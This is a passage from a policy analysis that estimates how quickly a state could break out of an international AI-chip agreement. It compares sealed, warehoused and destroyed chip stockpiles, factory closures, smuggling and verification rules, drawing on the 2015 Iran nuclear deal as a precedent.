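| Sealed in a working hall | 59–77 days | A broken seal or a warm hall | 58–76 days | Yes / No / No |
| Warehouse, ready hall elsewhere | 77–138 days | A broken seal, or racks leaving the store | 76–137 days | Yes / Only if installation is slow / No |
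| Warehouse, no ready hall | 77–138 days, after at least 103 days of building | Cooling units at a new site | 76–120 days at Colossus's pace | Yes / Only if governments act on the building work / No |
| Destroyed, chip factories still running under monitoring | 79–147 days | Chips missing from a delivery or a factory's count | 78–146 days if the seizure is open | Yes / Only if the state relies on slow domestic output / No |
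| Destroyed, chip factories closed | 1 to 4.6 years | Staff, power and materials returning to a factory | 11 months to 4.5 years | Yes / Yes / Only if the factories are gone as well as shut |

All the figures are illustrative, and the last row rests largely on guesses about how fast a state could reopen or rebuild a factory.

### The arithmetic for stored chips

Chips sealed in a working hall would take one to 19 days to restart, by the earlier estimate. Adding 58 days of computing gives a total of 59 to 77 days. With a seal that reports remotely, the other side loses about a day of that time.

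If the chips have to travel to a ready hall, installation takes 19 to 80 days, the range consistent with the Colossus dates. The whole breakout then takes 77 to 138 days. A government that needs 90 days would have enough time only if installation took at least 33 days, and it couldn't know in advance whether installation would take that long.

If the state has no hall ready, the breakout takes just as long, and the extra warning comes from the 103 days of conversion before it. As in the worked example, an alarm on day 60 of the conversion gives 120 days of warning, and one just after the seals break gives 76. Building at an ordinary commercial pace, which takes about a year, would give much more warning. An alarm halfway through construction would leave about 182 days of building and 77 of breakout, or 259 days.

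Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the warning time falls to days for chips stored in a working hall and to about 18 days for chips in a warehouse. Without a ready hall, it is 62 days if governments act on day 60.

### How fast the world makes chips

If a state destroys its surplus chips while factories keep producing, its breakout time depends on how soon it can get 100,000 H100-equivalents from new output.

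Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025. That total is probably slightly high because, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The cut would lower the quarter's total by roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. For the fourth quarter, Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales by company, gives 2.96 million for Nvidia and about 4.5 million for the five largest designers together.

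No total for late 2026 is available, so it has to come from the trend. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Carrying the last quarter of 2025 forward by three quarters gives:

4.5 million × 2.5^(3/4) ≈ 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026

Google's figures fit this. Its chips accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of them at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, so they roughly doubled over the same period. The real total could still be lower. Epoch sees some signs of slowing growth, though they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes most of its ranges as about 1.5 times in either direction, which would put the total between 6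 and 13.5 million.

World output of nine million H100-equivalents a quarter is about 98,000 a day, so the whole stockpile equals roughly one day of output, or between 16 and 37 hours given the wide range. The chips Broadcom shipped averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so 40,000 of them would replace 100,000 H100s.

| Share of world output diverted | Days to collect 100,000, at 9 million a quarter | Days at 1 million a quarter |
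|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102 | 920 |
| 5% | 20 | 184 |
| 10% | 10 | 92 |
| All of it | 1 | 9 |

The last column is for a hypothetical agreement that cuts production to about a ninth of its present level. Even then, a state that could seize a tenth of output would replace its stock in three months.

### Which chips a state could take

A government can only seize chips within its reach. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. The United States could not order TSMC's Taiwanese plants to keep supplying a breakout, but it would hardly need to, because 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that share, about 70,000 H100-equivalents would arrive on an average day, and the government could requisition enough in two days. Adding 19 days for installation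 and 58 for the run gives the 79 days in the table.

China receives about 10% of the world's AI computing power, counting the chips it makes itself. Ten days of that supply would be enough in theory, but foreign suppliers would stop shipping once a breakout became public. Huawei, China's main domestic chip designer, produced about 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2025. At that rate, replacing the stockpile would take 70 days, and the whole breakout would take 147. Epoch cautions against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally, and output may have grown since. A state could also start computing before the last chips arrived, which would shorten the 147 days.

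A secret diversion would be slower, but the other side might learn of it much later. Someone who took 1% of output for 102 days would then need another 77 days to install the chips and finish the run. If inspectors compared records only once a quarter and caught the first discrepancy after 90 days, they would have 89 days of warning, but they could have none if they missed it.

Inspectors' chances of catching a 1% loss depend on where they count. The commentary on the draft treaty published with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests monitoring memory production, processor fabrication, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. The count at each stage should match the count at the next. The obvious way to hide chips is to report them as scrap, since every factory throws away faulty chips and can overstate how many. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as working until inspectors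 certify its destruction, and drafters could extend that rule to rejects on the production line.

Past smuggling suggests what can happen without such counts. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, more than six times the stockpile considered here. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. The gap is about what 100,000 H100s would have cost. Epoch published these findings in September 2026, more than eight months after the period they cover, although governments may have known sooner. A delay that long would be about three times the 77-day breakout.

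### Why surviving halls undo most of the benefit

For a state that has a data hall ready and keeps its chips in a warehouse, breakout takes at least 77 days. If it had destroyed the chips instead but could seize deliveries on the American scale, breakout would take 79 days, only two days longer.

Removing the hall instead would have added the 103 days of conversion to the warning time. While factories are producing 98,000 H100-equivalents a day, a powered building is much harder to replace than the chips, but halls of the right size are not rare. Epoch puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which works out at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the first Colossus.

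The comparison also leaves out the chips the state would still be running lawfully. A country that destroyed 100,000 surplus chips and kept a million working on permitted inference could expel the inspectors and switch 100,000 of the working chips to training. It would have no seals to break or chips to install, so the breakout would take 58 days, or somewhat longer if the agreement had required slow links between groups of chips. Inspectors on site would notice at once, but they would have less time than if the state had reopened a sealed store. Destroying the surplus lengthens breakout only if the working chips are few, slow to connect, or in places where the state cannot easily take them over.

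### Closing the factories

Closing the factories lengthens warning much more, by an amount that depends on what "closed" means. A state that starts again has to get a factory running and then wait for the chips. Building a processor in layers on a silicon wafer typically takes three months or more, and joining it to its memory and testing it takes several more weeks. Epoch's model of chip supply includes separate manufacturing lags for the wafers, the packaging and the memory. Four to five months is a reasonable estimate for the whole process.

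| What the closure leaves behind | Time until 100,000 chips exist | Breakout time with a ready hall |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that still make phone chips | 4–6 months to switch over (guess) | 6.5–8.5 months |
| Idle factories in working order | 6–12 months to reopen (guess), then 4–5 to make the chips | 12–20 months |
| No suitable factories, but toolmakers survive | 3–4 years to build, then 4–5 months | 3.5–4.6 years |
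| Neither factories nor toolmakers | A decade or more, on MIRI's estimate | A decade or more |

The building time is based on two recent TSMC plants. TSMC began its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip, took a little under three years. Both projects had TSMC's engineers and an intact network of suppliers, but they were commercial, and a desperate government might build faster. Nobody has published a record of reopening an advanced factory after years of disuse, so the estimate in the second row is little better than a guess.

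The phone-chip row is the difficult case for any agreement. The book's commentary says some processes used for AI chips also make smartphone chips, and it describes a ban on new AI chips that would let factories keep making other products under inspection. Such a factory would keep its machines tuned and its staff employed. To switch to AI chips, the state would still need memory and packaging, both scarce, but it would not need to rebuild anything. Closing the factories would avoid this, but the world would lose most of its supply of advanced electronics.

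A sudden closure would also leave many unfinished chips on the production lines. If factories make three million H100-equivalents a month and each chip takes four months to make, about 12 million would be unfinished at any time, as many as in 120 stockpiles. Inspectors would have to oversee their completion and register them, or destroy them too.

### Would rebuilding really take a decade?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were both decommissioned, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure, but they give no calculation. The claim is plausible for today's supply chain, because so much of it depends on one or a few firms. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology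 in mass production only in 2019. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch describes as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

Rebuilding could take less time for several reasons. A state that rebuilt would know what worked, which ASML did not in 2006, and it would have engineers who had done the job before, unless the closure had lasted long enough for them to retire. Export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it already gets its chips from a separate manufacturing chain that works without extreme ultraviolet machines. Some of Huawei's chips reportedly contain foreign parts bought before the controls tightened, so its example does not prove that China could start from nothing, but a ban would have to dismantle the older equipment as well.

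The state would also need a much smaller industry than the one it had lost. About 60 processors the size of an H100's fit on one wafer. If half of them worked, 100,000 chips would take about 3,300 wafers, which a small line handling 1,000 wafers a month could make in a little over three months. The chips would also need half a million stacks of memory. Rebuilding even a pilot line of this size would still be very hard.

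Algorithms are the larger problem for the decade claim. If the computation needed for a model of given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then after ten years:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in about six days, and the run would fall below even the 10²² FLOP threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Scher and colleagues warn that without a halt to this trend, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A decade without factories therefore gives a decade of warning only if the research ban holds for about as long. If the ban failed after five years, the same run would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand hidden chips could complete in under a month.

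### MIRI's reasons, and the best case for destruction

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that existing chips make breakout too quick. They answer that strong verification and the will to enforce it should be enough to stop a state in time. They also sought a balance between what would work and what governments might accept, and they concede that theirs may not be the best one. The book's commentary adds that the right to make and own chips without other states taking protective action gives countries a reason to join.

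That commentary treats factories as a bigger risk than chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many, so a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The proposed rules therefore make it easier for members to buy chips than chipmaking machines.

The best argument for destroying chips is that storage works only while every part of the arrangement works. The seals have to signal tampering, inspectors have to keep their access, and a government has to treat an ambiguous alarm as urgent within weeks. Iran withheld camera footage for more than a year, and other governments tolerated it. Destroyed chips remain unusable even if inspectors leave. Destroying chips and closing factories is also the only arrangement in the first table that would give a slow government a year to respond, and only if the factories could not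 reopen quickly.

The cost to owners may also be lower than the purchase price. In the same overview, Epoch reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. H100s date from 2022, so by that measure they have lost most of their value for frontier training, though they would still be useful for inference.

However, destruction makes hidden chips more valuable. If both sides have 100,000 chips in sealed stores and one breaks out, the other can unseal its own. If both sides agreed to destroy their chips but one secretly kept 10,000, the other could not match it for months or years. A government deciding whether to sign would probably give heavy weight to being able to respond. That ability would not reassure someone who thinks superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, because both countries would then be racing to unseal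 their chips. Epoch's estimate of the number of smuggled chips has a wide range, which suggests that each side would be uncertain about how many chips the other had kept.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under the deal, it kept 5,060 of them enriching at Natanz and about 1,000 at Fordow, where they were not to enrich uranium. Iran moved the other 13,000 or so, along with much of the pipework, into storage in another hall of the Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could take machines out to replace broken ones.

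The deal treated other items differently. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. The concrete was less final than it looked, because Iran had quietly bought spare tubes for the reactor before giving up the originals, according to a 2019 statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation.

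The American government said that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, here the time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, disputed this in The New York Times in June 2015 and put the figure at about three months. His main complaint was that the official estimate counted only the 5,060 permitted centrifuges, when a state racing for a bomb would also reinstall the stored ones. He also thought that officials overestimated how much uranium a bomb needs and underestimated how much enriched material Iran could recover from solid forms. He suggested requiring Iran to destroy or export the spare centrifuges, which Iran had refused to do. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the physicist David Albright, estimated about seven months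 if Iran quickly reinstalled around a thousand of its more advanced centrifuges.

Defenders of the official figure replied that reinstallation would be slow, since Iran would have to reconnect thousands of centrifuges to dismantled pipework and test them, and that inspectors would see the first machine leave storage. A simplified calculation shows how much the speed of reinstallation matters. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and a first-generation Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year.

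| How fast Iran reinstalls 13,000 machines | Time to enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 months |
| At a steady rate over six months | 6 months |
| All at once | Under 4 months |

The three rows are close to the three published estimates but do not match them exactly, because they leave out the advanced machines and any uranium Iran had already enriched. The experts disagreed mainly about installation speed rather than physics, and nobody had good evidence on that speed because Iran had never reinstalled thousands of centrifuges in a hurry. Estimates for sealed chips will also lack good evidence on speed until someone times a restart.

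Later events did not settle the argument. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began openly exceeding its limits in July 2019. By early 2022, American officials were talking about a breakout time of weeks. That time had shrunk over several years, largely because Iran built up a stock of enriched uranium and installed newer centrifuges, some of which it made after the deal. The stored machines mattered less than Iran's ability to produce better ones. A chip agreement that sealed old H100s but let factories keep making newer chips could fail in the same way.

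### Storage rules that lengthen the warning

The table starts from the easiest case for the state, 100,000 chips sealed in a working hall, and assumes a restart in seven days. Seven days is a guess from the middle of the range given earlier. Each row changes only the condition it describes.

| Rule | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None, chips in a working hall | 65 days | 7 days |
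| Transceivers held elsewhere, 30 days to replace (guess) | 95 days | 10 days |
| Chips in a warehouse, ready hall elsewhere | 77 days | 19 days |
| Chips in a warehouse, and preparing a ready hall counts as a violation | 180 days | 122 days |
| Chips split among four halls that cannot work together | 241 days | 7 days |
| Half the chips destroyed | 124 days | 7 days |
| Nine tenths of the chips destroyed | 592 days | 8 days |

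Storing the optical transceivers away from the chips is roughly comparable to removing the pipework at Natanz. It is cheap and leaves the owner's chips untouched. The added warning time depends on where the transceivers are and who can make more. If they are under seal in the same country, the state can break a second set of seals and refit the transceivers within days. If they are abroad, the state has to buy or make new ones, so the 30-day figure might be far too long for China, where the leading makers are, and about right for the United States. The rule does little for the lower limit, because a few thousand chips could still run over copper cables.

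Keeping chips away from ready halls is the only rule that substantially lengthens the warning time for both stored and destroyed chips. Most of the gain comes from treating the hall itself as a violation, as Wohlstetter proposed. In practice, there would be many lawful halls for inference, and a state might clear one out for the stored chips. It would avoid the construction but lose the work the removed machines were doing.

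The value of splitting the stock is hard to judge. The 241-day figure applies if each group of 25,000 chips has to complete the run alone. If the state can link the halls well enough, the time falls back to 65 days or slightly more. Four stores give inspectors four chances to see a seal break, though a state attempting an open breakout would not care about being seen.

Splitting a stockpile works much better across a border. If half of each side's chips were in a third country that both trusted, a state could reach only 50,000 chips without sending soldiers abroad, and its run would take 117 days instead of 58. Destroying half the chips would cause the same delay, but the owner could get back chips stored abroad when the agreement ended. Russia held Iran's uranium under a similar arrangement, although Russia was a party to that deal. A neutral host for American and Chinese chips would have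 to withstand considerable pressure.

Destroying part of the stock makes a large run take longer in proportion to the share destroyed, but barely changes how soon a state could pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Destroying nine tenths and adding the rule on ready halls would give about 707 days of warning for the large run and 123 for the 10²⁴ FLOP run.

Replacing destroyed chips would also limit the warning time gained from partial destruction. At late-2026 output, a state that had destroyed 90,000 chips could replace them with less than a day of world production. A cap on stored chips would have to come with a matching cap on new ones, and inspectors would have to check both.
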